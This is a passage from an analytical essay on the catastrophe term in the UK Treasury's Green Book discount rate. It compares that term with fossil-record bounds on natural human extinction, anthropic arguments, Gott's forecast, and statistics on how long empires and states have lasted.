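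The formula has no term for extinction. Freeman and Groom calculated that if the 1 percent were literally an annual extinction risk, the chance of extinction within a century would be 63 percent, and they advise against basing the discount rate on existential risk. The other components of the old L are handled outside the formula. Officials should allow for obsolescence when they estimate a project's benefits, which lets them treat a reservoir differently from a computer system.

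Leaving extinction out sets its hazard at zero, which is not strictly correct but hardly matters for ordinary projects. Stern's allowance for extinction is 0.1 percentage points, less than the 0.125 that Freeman and Groom add by rounding. Over several centuries the omission would matter a good deal, but for benefits more than 125 years away Freeman and Groom want officials to drop the standard rates and analyze welfare explicitly. To do that properly, officials would have to include the chance of extinction and justify their estimate of it.

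### What the new 1 percent is for

The premium for project risk has nothing to do with survival. Two imaginary projects that each pay £100 on average illustrate this. National income is equally likely to be 20 percent above or 20 percent below its expected level. A toll bridge pays £120 if income is high and £80 if it is low, because people travel more when they are better off. A food reserve pays £80 if income is high and £120 if it is low.

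With μ = 1, a pound is worth 1/1.2, or 0.83, in the good case and 1/0.8, or 1.25, in the bad one. On average, the bridge's payments are worth 100 in these units, the food reserve's payments are worth 108.3, and a guaranteed £100 is worth 104.2. The bridge is therefore worth the same as a guaranteed £96 and the food reserve the same as a guaranteed £104, so the bridge should have a higher discount rate than a safe project, and the food reserve a lower one.

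Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that governments can ignore the risk of a project because they spread it over so many taxpayers that each one's share is negligible. Freeman and Groom think recent evidence makes this difficult to support. Spreading works for a risk specific to one project, such as an unexpected cavern under a tunnel, but it does little for a recession, which affects all taxpayers at once.

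The right size for the premium is less clear. The standard welfare model multiplies μ by the variance of consumption and by the project's sensitivity to consumption, which gives a very small premium. If consumption varies by 2 percent from year to year, for example, a project that moves one for one with the economy needs a premium of 0.05 percent. Adding rare disasters to the model raises the estimate to between 0.3 and 0.5 percent, and Freeman and Groom think 0.5 percent is defensible once every source of risk is included. They get 1.9 percent from the returns that private investors demand. Respondents to their survey favored about 1 percent, and comparable guidance in other countries mostly falls between 0 and 2 percent.

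One percent is a fair compromise between those figures, as 0.8 or 1.3 percent would be. The inquiry rejected the old reasons for the number and then arrived at the same number, which is a little suspicious, and convenience probably played some part. But the estimates for the new premium at least measure what L is now supposed to represent, which the death rates did not.

Freeman and Groom break most sharply with the old approach on projects that protect against disaster, such as pandemic preparedness or defenses against the worst terrorist attacks. They call these projects social insurance and would set the premium for them at −0.5 percent. Like the food reserve, these projects bring the most benefit when society is doing worst. The total rate would be 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent for the first 30 years, and would fall to 0.75 percent instead of 2.25 percent after 75 years.

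The gap widens over long periods. Under the proposed schedule, a benefit a century away has a weight of about 8 percent if it comes from an ordinary project and 34 percent if it comes from social insurance. Under the previous rates, the weight was 5 percent for both. The hypothetical £45 million flood barrier that prevents £100 million of damage in 30 years would still fail at 3 percent, where the damage counts as £41 million. It would pass easily at 1.5 percent, where the damage counts as £64 million, but that rate would apply only if the Treasury accepted that the barrier protects against a large enough disaster.

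The old L gave such projects no special treatment, and it applied its extra 1 percent for catastrophe to the benefits of preventing catastrophe.

### What the Treasury decided

The government lowered the headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. According to the University of York (2026), the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the change in the autumn Budget, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. They also committed the Treasury to reviewing the rate every five years. The revised manual came out on 28 October 2026, according to the update log on the web page for HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013). The Treasury's formal response, available on the page for its *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026), dates from the same day, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026).

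The headline rate of 3 percent is not enough to show what L now means, because two different calculations produce it. The review adds 2 percent for a safe benefit and 1 percent for project risk. The old formula gives the same total if the Treasury only lowers its growth forecast from 2 to 1.5 percent, since it then adds 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1.5 percent for growth and 1 percent for catastrophic risk. An official who sees only the new total could still believe that a third of it is for catastrophic risk.

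Since ministers accepted most of the review, they seem more likely to have had the first calculation in mind. In that case, the 1 percent is now a price for risk and not a hazard rate, so dividing 1 by it to get 100 years doesn't tell us how long civilization is expected to last. If they meant the second calculation, the 1 percent keeps the mixed meaning it had in February 2026, and the extinction hazard is still an unknown fraction of it.

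### Whether 100 years was ever an official forecast

The Treasury never adopted 100 years as a forecast of how long society would last. The best evidence is the schedule of long-term rates published with L in 2003, which started at 3.5 percent and fell in steps to 1 percent for benefits more than 300 years away. If L had been a constant extinction hazard of 1 percent, it would have accounted for all of that final rate, leaving nothing for pure time preference or growth. The chance that anyone would be alive to receive those benefits would also have been 5 percent or less, so there would have been little reason to publish a rate for them.

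The point is clearer in guidance that Joseph Lowe wrote for the Treasury in 2008. It set out a second schedule for projects that affect later generations, with pure time preference removed, and the rate for benefits more than 300 years away came to 0.86 percent. That is lower than L alone. A fixed hazard of 1 percent could produce such a rate only if people expected to become steadily poorer, by about 0.14 percent a year, and the Treasury was not predicting that. It had scaled down the first schedule's rates in proportion, which is a reasonable way to adjust a rule of thumb but would be strange if L were a probability of extinction.

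The forecast has some basis. Newbery's figure was for the end of mankind, and a constant hazard of that size implies a mean survival time of 100 years. The Treasury cited the figure in support of L but defined the risk more broadly. The century is therefore best described as derived from one economist's figure for a perceived risk, which happened to agree with the British death rate.

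## What the fossil record allows

Stern's team admitted that a hazard of 0.1 percent a year was hard to reconcile with humanity's long survival, but they didn't quantify the conflict. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated a limit on the natural extinction rate, which is the yearly probability of human extinction from causes that our ancestors also faced, such as asteroids and volcanoes. They conclude that this rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, given that humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. That limit is about a fourteenth of Stern's hazard and less than a hundredth of the Treasury's.

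### How long survival limits the hazard

Humans have survived every natural danger of the past 200,000 years, including any that nobody has identified. The length of that record can therefore be used to estimate the natural extinction risk, even though there are no past human extinctions to count. This is more reliable than adding up the known natural dangers, because the estimates for those are uncertain and the list may be incomplete.

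Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the survival formula e^(−ht), but they hold t at the age of the species and vary h, to see how well each possible hazard predicts the survival that actually happened. A hazard of 1 in 100 million a year predicts it almost perfectly, with a 99.8 percent chance of lasting 200,000 years, so they use that as a baseline. The relative likelihood of any other hazard is its chance of producing the record divided by the baseline's chance. Since the baseline's chance is so close to 1, the hazard that has a relative likelihood of L is approximately

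h = −ln L / t

For an L of one in a million, −ln L is 13.8. Dividing by 200,000 years gives a limit of 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. For an L of one in ten, −ln L is 2.3 and the limit is 1 in 87,000 a year.

| Record of survival | Relative likelihood at the limit | Highest yearly hazard | Minimum mean lifespan | Stern's 0.1 percent exceeds it | The Green Book's 1 percent exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
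| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | one in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 14,000 years | 14 times | 140 times |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | one in ten | 1 in 87,000 | 87,000 years | 87 times | 870 times |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | one in ten | 1 in 870,000 | 870,000 years | 870 times | 8,700 times |

At an annual hazard of 0.1 percent, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−200), or about 10^(−87). At 1 percent, it is about 10^(−869). Both chances are too small for luck to explain humanity's survival over that period.

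The 200,000-year figure is based on anatomically modern fossils found in Ethiopia. Fossils from Morocco are about 315,000 years old but have a more primitive braincase. If they count as modern humans, the limits for *Homo sapiens* fall to 1 in 23,000 and 1 in 137,000.

The lowest limit, 1 in 870,000, is also the least secure. It is based on the 2-million-year record of the genus *Homo*, which includes modern humans and their closest extinct relatives. A genus survives as long as any one of its species does, and *Homo* has already outlived *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals. A single species could therefore face a higher hazard than the genus as a whole.

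The lifespans in the table are minimums, not forecasts. A hazard of zero always fits a record of unbroken survival best, so the record can't set a lower limit on the hazard. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) gets a single estimate by dividing one by three times the number of years without a failure, a formula for failures that have never happened. For 200,000 years, this gives a hazard of about 2 in a million a year, or a mean lifespan of 600,000 years using the unrounded hazard.

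The same limits apply to the average hazard over the period, so the hazard need not have been constant and could have been higher for a time. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year that lasted only 1,000 years would have left a 37 percent chance of survival. Humans could have survived such a period without remarkable luck, but 0.1 percent can't have been the normal level.

### Why a relative likelihood is not a probability

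The likelihood is the probability of the record given the hazard. To work out the probability of the hazard given the record, a reader also needs to decide how plausible each hazard was before she looked at the record. A relative likelihood of one in ten therefore does not mean there is a 10 percent chance that the hazard is above 1 in 87,000.

Suppose the hazard must be either the baseline or 1 in 87,000. If the two seemed equally plausible before considering the fossil record, the record makes the baseline ten times as likely as the higher hazard, which then has a probability of 1 in 11. If the higher hazard seemed a hundred times as plausible beforehand, it is still ten times as likely as the baseline.

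With a continuous range of hazards, the answer depends on how she spreads her initial belief. If she gives equal weight to intervals of equal width, such as 1 to 2 in 100,000 and 2 to 3 in 100,000, the probability that the hazard exceeds 1 in 87,000 is 10 percent. If she gives equal weight to each power of ten between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100, the probability is about 0.6 percent. In a footnote to *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas likewise cautions that someone who strongly favored high hazards at the start could remain confident that the hazard is above even the 1-in-14,000 limit.

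This hardly matters for the discount rates. Anyone who still thinks the natural hazard was 0.1 percent all along must have started with odds of more than 10^87 to 1 in its favor. It matters more for the 1-in-87,000 limit, because reasonable people's starting odds could easily differ by a factor of ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call it "likely" that the true rate is below that limit, but this is justified only for someone who didn't strongly favor high hazards to begin with.

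### Other species and known dangers

If the natural extinction hazard for humans is below 1 in 14,000 per year, similar species should typically last longer than 14,000 years, and events that could kill everyone should happen less than once every 14,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked both predictions.

Paleontologists count extinctions per million species-years, so a rate of 1 means a species lasts a million years on average. The highest estimate for mammals in the comparison is 1.8, or a mean lifespan of about 560,000 years. Another fossil estimate is 0.4, or 2.5 million years. Estimates from molecular family trees range from 0.2 to 0.4 for primates and are as low as 0.023 for mammals in general, although the methods have critics. Stern's 0.1 percent a year is more than 500 times the highest of these rates. The rate of 1.8 slightly exceeds the 1-in-870,000 limit, which is another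 reason not to rely on the genus record, but it is only about a sixth of the 1-in-87,000 limit.

*Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of modern humans, lasted more than 1.7 million years, and *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000. The median species of hominin, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for bias in the fossil sample. Our own lineage probably drove some of these species to extinction, so estimates of natural risk based on their lifespans may be too high. Modern humans' wide geographic range, huge population and varied diet also protect against extinction, though large bodies and slow reproduction sometimes increase the risk.

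Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then compare their limits with how often particular disasters occur:

| Event | About once in |
|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 to 1.1 million years |
| Flood basalt, a vast outpouring of lava | 32 million years |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years |
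| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years |

Stern's standard example of a cause of extinction was a devastating meteorite. Even if every impact by an asteroid at least 5 km across killed everyone, these impacts would account for only one six-thousandth of the 0.1 percent annual extinction risk he assumed. Asteroids around 1 km across hit more often, but some researchers think they would not cause a global catastrophe.

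An older estimate put volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometers at one every 1.1 million years, but a 2018 estimate raised the frequency to one every 17,000 years. The newer figure is about five times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' 1-in-87,000 limit on extinction risk and slightly below their 1-in-14,000 limit, although they write that it exceeds the 1-in-14,000 limit. Eruptions can be more frequent than a limit on extinctions allows because an eruption need not cause extinction. If the newer estimate is right, humans have lived through about a dozen such eruptions, so a typical one can't be very likely to kill everybody.

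The largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) cites a speculative hypothesis that the eruption reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Later evidence suggests the disaster was milder. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most other great apes show no population collapse at the time. Baum reports that some climate modelers once estimated global cooling of 8 to 17 degrees Celsius, while recent work finds less than 4 degrees in the parts of Africa where people lived.

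Mass extinctions are rarer still. Five major ones have occurred in the past 541 million years, or about one every 108 million years. Including 13 lesser ones shortens the average interval to 30 million years.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

The calculation from survival suffers from survivorship bias, because only members of a surviving species can do it. They will find that their species survived whether the danger was low or their ancestors were lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years doesn't even rule out a universe in which disasters typically sterilize a region like ours every 10,000 years, since any observers would live in one of the regions that happened to escape.

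To measure the bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add an event to their model, the point at which a species becomes able to study its own past. They call this observerhood, and they recalculate the likelihoods using only histories in which humans reach it before dying out. They try four models of its timing:

- A single chance step, such as a mutation that makes language possible, is equally likely in any year.
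- A single step becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows.
- Several chance steps have to happen in order.
- Observerhood takes a fixed number of years, with no element of chance.

If observerhood requires one step that is equally likely in any year, the bias is small, however improbable the step. The 1-in-14,000 limit loosens at most to 1 in 12,000, and the 1-in-87,000 limit to about 1 in 53,000. For example, suppose the extinction hazard were 0.1 percent a year and observerhood would take a million years on average. Nearly every such species would die out first. The few that reached observerhood would do so after 1,000 years on average, because hardly any would survive much longer. Their scientists would therefore find that their species was young, whereas ours is 200,000 years old. Requiring two steps would only raise the typical age to about 2,000 years.

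The bound fails if observers take a fixed time, τ, to appear. The likelihood is then e^(−h(t − τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ is the full 200,000 years, the exponent is zero and every hazard fits equally well, even 1 percent a year. A model with enough successive steps gives nearly the same result, because the total waiting time becomes highly predictable.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. At a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that much luck in survival should also accept some luck in early development, but the fixed-time model gives early observers no chance. The multistep model needs about 16 steps to make a survival record like ours typical at the 1-in-14,000 limit, and with that many steps, observers have less than a one-in-a-trillion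 chance of appearing within 10,000 years.

Archaeological evidence shows that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. A gap of more than 100,000 years doesn't suggest a fixed timetable, though art is very different from science.

Thomas goes further and argues that the original calculation needed no correction. He mainly disputes the claim by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, that people systematically underestimate any danger that could have prevented their own existence. In their example, each period brings a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. A period has no eruption with probability 0.5 and a survivable eruption with probability 0.05. Survivors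 will typically find an eruption in 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven, of their past periods, although the true chance is 5.5 times as high.

That arithmetic is correct, but Thomas argues that it leaves out the evidence from survival itself. With a true chance of 50 percent, humanity gets through each period with probability 0.55, so its chance of lasting 100 periods is about 10^(−26). With a true chance of one in eleven, it is about 1 in 5,000. Anyone who finds that her species has lasted 100 periods therefore already has strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Using p for the chance of an eruption and q for the chance of surviving one, the probability of a particular history with k eruptions in n periods, all of them survivable, is

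(pq)^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The factor q^k doesn't depend on p, so it doesn't affect how values of p compare. The rest of the expression is the formula for k heads in n coin flips, which is highest when p equals the observed frequency, k/n, so the two effects cancel exactly.

The same reasoning restores the bound in the fixed-time case. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humans became observers, and ask only what the length of the record adds. But if becoming an observer takes 200,000 years, having become one is evidence of a low hazard. Thomas counts all of the evidence, which is that humanity has survived for 200,000 years and has produced observers by now. The likelihood is then e^(−ht) multiplied by the chance that a surviving species has observers by year t. That chance doesn't depend on h, so the original limits apply again.

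Thomas illustrates this with an imaginary Martian who studies Earth and whose existence never depended on human survival. She could use our 200,000 years of survival as evidence about the extinction rate. A human who knows the same facts differs from her only in knowing that he is the human and not the Martian, and Thomas can't see how that would bear on the rate. He admits that a step in his argument is controversial, because philosophers disagree about what people should believe before they know who they are. His case still seems the better one. How long other mammal species have lasted supports the same conclusion, and that evidence doesn't depend on human survival.

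Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of Earth's formation to avoid the bias. If disasters often sterilized whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster arrived. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They conclude from this, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such disasters strike a habitable planet less than about once in a billion years. The result covers only events that sterilize a planet permanently, so it can't replace the fossil bound for an eruption or disease that kills humans but leaves other life.

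### Natural events in a modern economy

The fossil bound assumes that a natural event is no more dangerous to people today than it was to foragers. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, disputes this because the human population has changed far more than natural events have over the past 200,000 years.

Solar storms are his clearest example. A forager would not have noticed one, but a severe storm today could disable power grids, satellites and pipelines. The storm of 1859 disrupted telegraphs, and estimates of how often storms that size occur range from once a century to once in 500 years. Stronger ones struck in 660 BCE, 775 and 994, when there was no electrical equipment to damage. Humanity has survived thousands of such storms, but that is not evidence that an economy can run after one.

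A small asteroid can also be more dangerous than it used to be, because a government could mistake its explosion for a nuclear attack. Baum, who raises this worry, counts seven impacts between 1990 and 2018 that prompted some kind of military reaction. Even human survival through the ice ages is weak evidence that civilization would survive another. Humans have lived through one or two cycles between glacial and warm periods, but civilization is only about 10,000 years old and has never been through a glacial period.

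These examples are persuasive about collapse, but most don't show a higher chance of extinction. A solar storm that cuts off electricity could cause severe hunger and still leave many millions of people alive, so it doesn't belong in an extinction hazard. Baum cares about collapse because survivors might never rebuild. His argument widens the uncertainty, but he doesn't estimate the size of the risk.

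Disease is the exception, because modern conditions could turn a local extinction into a global one. An ancient pathogen might have killed an isolated band of foragers and died out with them, leaving no trace for archaeologists. Today a similar pathogen could spread by air to every large city. Baum cites an estimate of 1.6 percent a year for pandemics that kill at least 0.1 percent of the world's population. Covid-19 was probably one of them and did not come close to ending civilization, so the figure for extinction must be much lower, but nobody knows by how much.

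Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a way to limit it. Suppose natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year, which is Stern's entire hazard. Modern conditions would then need to have raised the ancient risk at least 14-fold under the most cautious limit in the table, and at least 870-fold under the strictest. Most of the danger would come from how people now live, so calling it natural would be misleading. Modern life also offers protection that foragers lacked, including medicine, stored food and a population spread over every continent.

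### Gott's inference from age alone

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) used the same 200,000 years to forecast how long our species will last. He assumed that we are not observing it at a special time, which gives a 95 percent chance that we live in the middle 95 percent of its existence. At the start of that period, 2.5 percent of the total lies behind us and 97.5 percent ahead, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end, the past is 39 times as long as the future. Dividing and multiplying 200,000 years by 39 gives a future of between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years.

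Gott's general rule gives a chance of 1/(1 + Y) that something will last at least Y times its present age from now on. If humanity is 200,000 years old, its median remaining lifespan is also 200,000 years, and its chance of extinction within the next 1,000 years is 0.5 percent. A constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year makes that chance 63 percent. Gott's rule gives no finite mean lifespan to compare with Stern's 1,000 years, because the chance of survival falls too slowly as the period lengthens.

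In an interview for PBS's *J. Richard Gott III*, Gott pointed out that the total lifespan his estimate implies for humans is close to that of other species, such as 2 million years for an average mammal species and 300,000 for the Neanderthals. The agreement is reassuring but loose, because his range is so wide that few species would fall outside it.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that Gott's argument works only for someone who doesn't know how old the thing is. Once she knows its age, her forecast depends on what she already believed about how long such things last, after ruling out lifetimes shorter than that age. Gott's rule gives a ninety-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, which we reject because we know how long people live. Caves would therefore use the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale.

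There is a close mathematical connection between Gott's forecast and the fossil bound. Suppose someone initially gives equal weight to equal steps in the hazard, then updates on a record of T years. Her weight on each hazard h is T × e^(−hT), and averaging the chance of surviving another t years over all hazards gives

∫ T e^(−hT) × e^(−ht) dh, from 0 to infinity, = T/(T + t)

This becomes Gott's rule when t equals Y times T. Gott's forecast combines the fossil likelihood with a particular starting belief, and Caves objects that no one is obliged to share that belief. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report only the likelihood, which gives them a limit rather than a forecast, without having to defend a starting belief.

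*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) gets a much gloomier result by counting people instead of years. It revives the doomsday argument, which goes roughly as follows. Someone knows she belongs to a numbered group of either 10 or 100 people, then learns she is number seven. This was ten times as likely in the group of 10, so she should think the smaller group more likely than she did before. Applied to everyone who will ever live, the same reasoning favors a small total and therefore an early end.

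The paper concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe now exceeds 0.2 percent. If such a catastrophe always meant extinction and the hazard stayed constant, civilization's mean lifespan would be at most 500 years, between the figures implied by Stern and the Green Book. This doesn't contradict the fossil bound, which limits only the risk from natural causes. But the doomsday argument implies that the number of people who will ever live affects the odds of ordinary chance events, and Thomas gives good reasons to reject that.

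### Dangers without a long record

If the 1-in-14,000 limit is right, natural causes can make up at most 7 percent of Stern's 0.1 percent, and at most 0.7 percent of the Green Book's 1 percent. Natural disasters are the only example of a catastrophe that the Treasury still gives, but they can explain almost none of its 1 percent as a chance of extinction. Either rate is defensible as a chance of extinction only if nearly all of it comes from dangers that our ancestors did not face.

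The fossil record can't show whether such dangers are large enough, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state. Their method also works for a new danger, but we haven't lived with one long enough for it to be of much use. Over the 81 years from the first nuclear weapons in 1945 to 2026, the chance of survival is 92 percent at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and 44 percent at 1 percent, so neither rate makes our survival surprising. We would have to survive a new danger for about 230 years before our survival was ten-to-one evidence against a hazard of 1 percent a year, and for about 2,300 years if the hazard was 0.1 percent.

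## How long past states and empires lasted

Stern's yearly hazard of 0.1 percent and the 2003 Green Book's 1 percent might fit the end of a political order better than extinction, since the Green Book counted major wars. Historians have hundreds of fallen states to study, and the main counts imply that a typical state had a 0.3 to 0.5 percent chance of ending each year. By that measure, Stern's rate is three to five times too low and the Green Book's is two to three times too high.

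### The average lifespan of an empire

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied empires from a period of more than three millennia. Their lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, the pattern a constant hazard produces, so an old empire was no more likely to fall in a given year than a young one. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the data and gives a mean lifetime of 220 years for the 41 empires, which implies a hazard of 0.45 percent a year.

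The reprinted data allow a check, since they list 41 empires that lasted a total of 8,830 years. If the hazard is constant, the best estimate of it is the number of endings divided by that total, which is 0.46 percent a year and implies a mean duration of 215 years. The median is only 130 years. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted 1,000 years, and without it the mean falls to 196.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, did the same analysis for 168 empires from the past five thousand years and found a mean lifespan of 298 years, which implies a 0.34 percent chance of ending each year. An exponential distribution with that mean would have a standard deviation of 298 years and a median of 207, close to the actual figures of 310 and 210. A formal test also did not reject the exponential distribution. Ciliberti estimated the distribution's mean from the same data, which made the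 test slightly too easy to pass, but the fit looks close enough to pass a stricter version.

Harper's *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* fits a survival curve to the lifespans of 87 states and empires, which range from 14 to 1,150 years. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, published these lifespans in 2019. The curve falls by 0.35 percent a year, which corresponds to a mean lifespan of 286 years. Harper gives a half-life of about 82 years, but that must be a mistake, since his rate implies 198.

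### Deciding when a state has ended

Arbesman's data came from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who measured the areas of empires on historical maps. In *Size and Duration of Empires*, Taagepera (1978) had to tell temporary breakdowns from final ones. He proposed, "rather arbitrarily", that an empire has ended once a breakdown lasts more than 30 percent of the empire's previous lifespan. A 50-year breakdown hardly matters to a thousand-year-old empire, but five years of chaos might end one that had lasted a single ruler's lifetime.

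Foreign conquest was harder to classify. Taagepera treats the Hyksos, invaders who kept part of their power base in Syria and Palestine, as a break between Egypt's Middle and New Empires, but he treats the Kassite takeover of Babylon as Babylon continuing under foreign rule. If he had decided that Egypt quickly absorbed the Hyksos, the Middle and New Empires might have counted as a single empire of record length.

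Some durations measure how long a state stayed large rather than how long it survived. Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) counts only the time that a state held more than half of its peak area, and finds a median of 130 years that has not changed over five millennia. Arbesman's figures seem to follow a similar rule, because they list the Byzantine Empire as lasting only 350 years from 395 CE, although Constantinople fell to the Turks in 1453. The areas are also uncertain. For example, according to Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020), the firm evidence for the Medes' rule covers only the area around their capital, though scholars in the 1970s thought they ruled from Anatolia to central Iran or even Afghanistan.

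In Ciliberti's data, the Roman and Byzantine Empires each count as one state that lasted just over a millennium, while every Chinese dynasty counts separately. This choice greatly affects the estimated rate at which states end. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties between 221 BCE and 1912 CE. If every change of dynasty ended a state, one ended about every 97 years, which is close to 1 percent a year, the Green Book's rate. If imperial China was a single state, it ended once in 2,132 years, or about 0.05 percent a year, which is half of Stern's rate.

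Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes a larger list of more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties to 2021. He defines a state as a set of central institutions that use coercion to extract resources from a territory's people and impose rules on them. His dates follow expert opinion, with high and low estimates where experts disagree. He left out 30 political units because their dates or status as states were too doubtful. These include Elam and Venice, which are among the five longest-lived entries in Ciliberti's data. Elam lasts about 2,000 years in that data, compared with 1,000 in Arbesman's.

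An ending in Kemp's list can be the breakdown of a whole society, Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that put a new family on the Chinese throne. The guide to the data from CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, says that many of the endings were not disasters. It also describes a stricter version of the list, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

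### Whether states become more fragile with age

*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, including Kemp, contradicts Arbesman on how a state's risk of ending changes with age. The researchers used survival analysis, a method from medicine that compares the number of deaths at each age with the number of individuals who reached that age. They found that the risk rose steeply over a state's first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they analyzed 324 states from Kemp's list, dating from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE, and found the same pattern among 291 political units in Seshat, a database of past societies. The Seshat result is not a fully independent check, because Kemp had used Seshat as a source.

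People age far more severely than states. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). If a state's risk of collapse doubled that often for two centuries, it would double about 30 times and rise a billionfold. The risk levels off instead, which is why some states have lasted for millennia.

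Resource magazine's article on the research, *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), has a misleading title. Two hundred years is the age at which the risk stops rising, which can be quite different from the mean lifespan.

Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states lose resilience through environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality or institutions that exploit the population. They also found that the Pueblo societies of what is now the southwestern United States recovered more slowly after each successive crisis, in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE. This makes it plausible that states lose resilience as they get older, but it doesn't show which cause is responsible.

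Taagepera's dating rule may have hidden some aging in Arbesman's data. Under that rule, a 40-year breakdown ends an empire that is 100 years old but not one that is 500 years old, so a breakdown is less likely to count as the end of an older empire. Combining fragile and sturdy states in one dataset can also hide aging. The fragile ones fall first, which leaves mostly sturdy ones at later ages, so the measured risk can stay flat even if every state is getting weaker.

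Kemp's data could have the opposite bias. A kingdom that fell after five years may have left no record, or historians may never have considered it a state. If many short-lived states are missing, young states look safer than they were.

Harper concludes that the risk is constant, but his curve suggests that young civilizations were somewhat safer. It starts at about 107 civilizations, although he had only 87, so the curve can match the data only if very few fell in roughly the first 60 years. The study of 22 Chinese dynasties found the opposite, a power law under which the risk falls with age, but 22 cases are too few to settle much. The larger sample favors Scheffer and colleagues, though Ciliberti's empires fit a constant hazard well, and the dates behind both results are uncertain.

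Shrinking territory is also a poor predictor of an empire's end. Ciliberti's *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits a common curve of rise, peak and decline to the territory of several empires. Ciliberti estimates an empire's size by counting the modern countries inside its borders, and finds a clear decline only in empires that lasted more than three centuries. The others typically grew to their largest size and stayed there until they fell.

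### Why a rising hazard breaks the 1/h rule

If the hazard changes with age, the chance of surviving to age t depends on all the hazards up to that age:

S(t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫ h(s) ds, from 0 to t

The mean lifespan is still the area under the survival curve, but it no longer equals 1/h because h now changes with age. Suppose a state's yearly hazard rises in a straight line from zero to 0.5 percent at age 200, then stays there. These numbers are invented, but the shape resembles the one Scheffer and colleagues found.

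| Age of the state | Hazard at that age | 1/h | Actual mean years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | infinite | 292 |
| 50 years | 0.125 percent | 800 | 251 |
| 100 years | 0.25 percent | 400 | 223 |
| 200 years or more | 0.5 percent | 200 | 200 |

For a century-old state, even a correct measurement of the current hazard h makes 1/h too high an estimate, at 400 more years, nearly twice the true figure. Applying the hazard of old states to a new state gives an expected lifespan of 200 years, when the correct figure is 292. Once the hazard has leveled off, 1/h is correct, and the state's expected remaining lifespan stops shrinking.

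In this example, only 12 percent of the hypothetical states would end in their first century, compared with 29 percent under a constant hazard with the same mean lifespan. Ciliberti's sample of 168 should be large enough to detect a difference of that size, so the data count against aging this strong, at least among empires. Arbesman's sample of 41 could easily be too small to detect it.

### What outlasts a state

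Even a perfect estimate of how often states end would not give the hazard term for a discount rate, because empires usually have successors. Taagepera describes these successors as new entities with a different name, ethnic and cultural identity, and geographical focus. But most of the people and their skills may remain. A canal from Egypt's Middle Empire could water the same fields under the Hyksos, who gradually adopted Egyptian culture.

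If the end of a state destroyed a project's benefits one time in five, Arbesman's hazard of 0.45 percent a year would add only 0.09 percentage points to the discount rate, about as much as Stern's allowance for extinction. Nobody knows whether one in five is right. Kemp's data don't yet separate collapses that killed many people from changes of ruler, and he lists adding this distinction among the most useful improvements.

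The collapse of some states may have helped the survivors. Resilience quotes a calculation that put wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire at three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. According to *The People's History of Collapse*, Kemp questions in his book *Goliath's Curse* whether collapse is necessarily a disaster for ordinary people.

### Many separate states and one connected world

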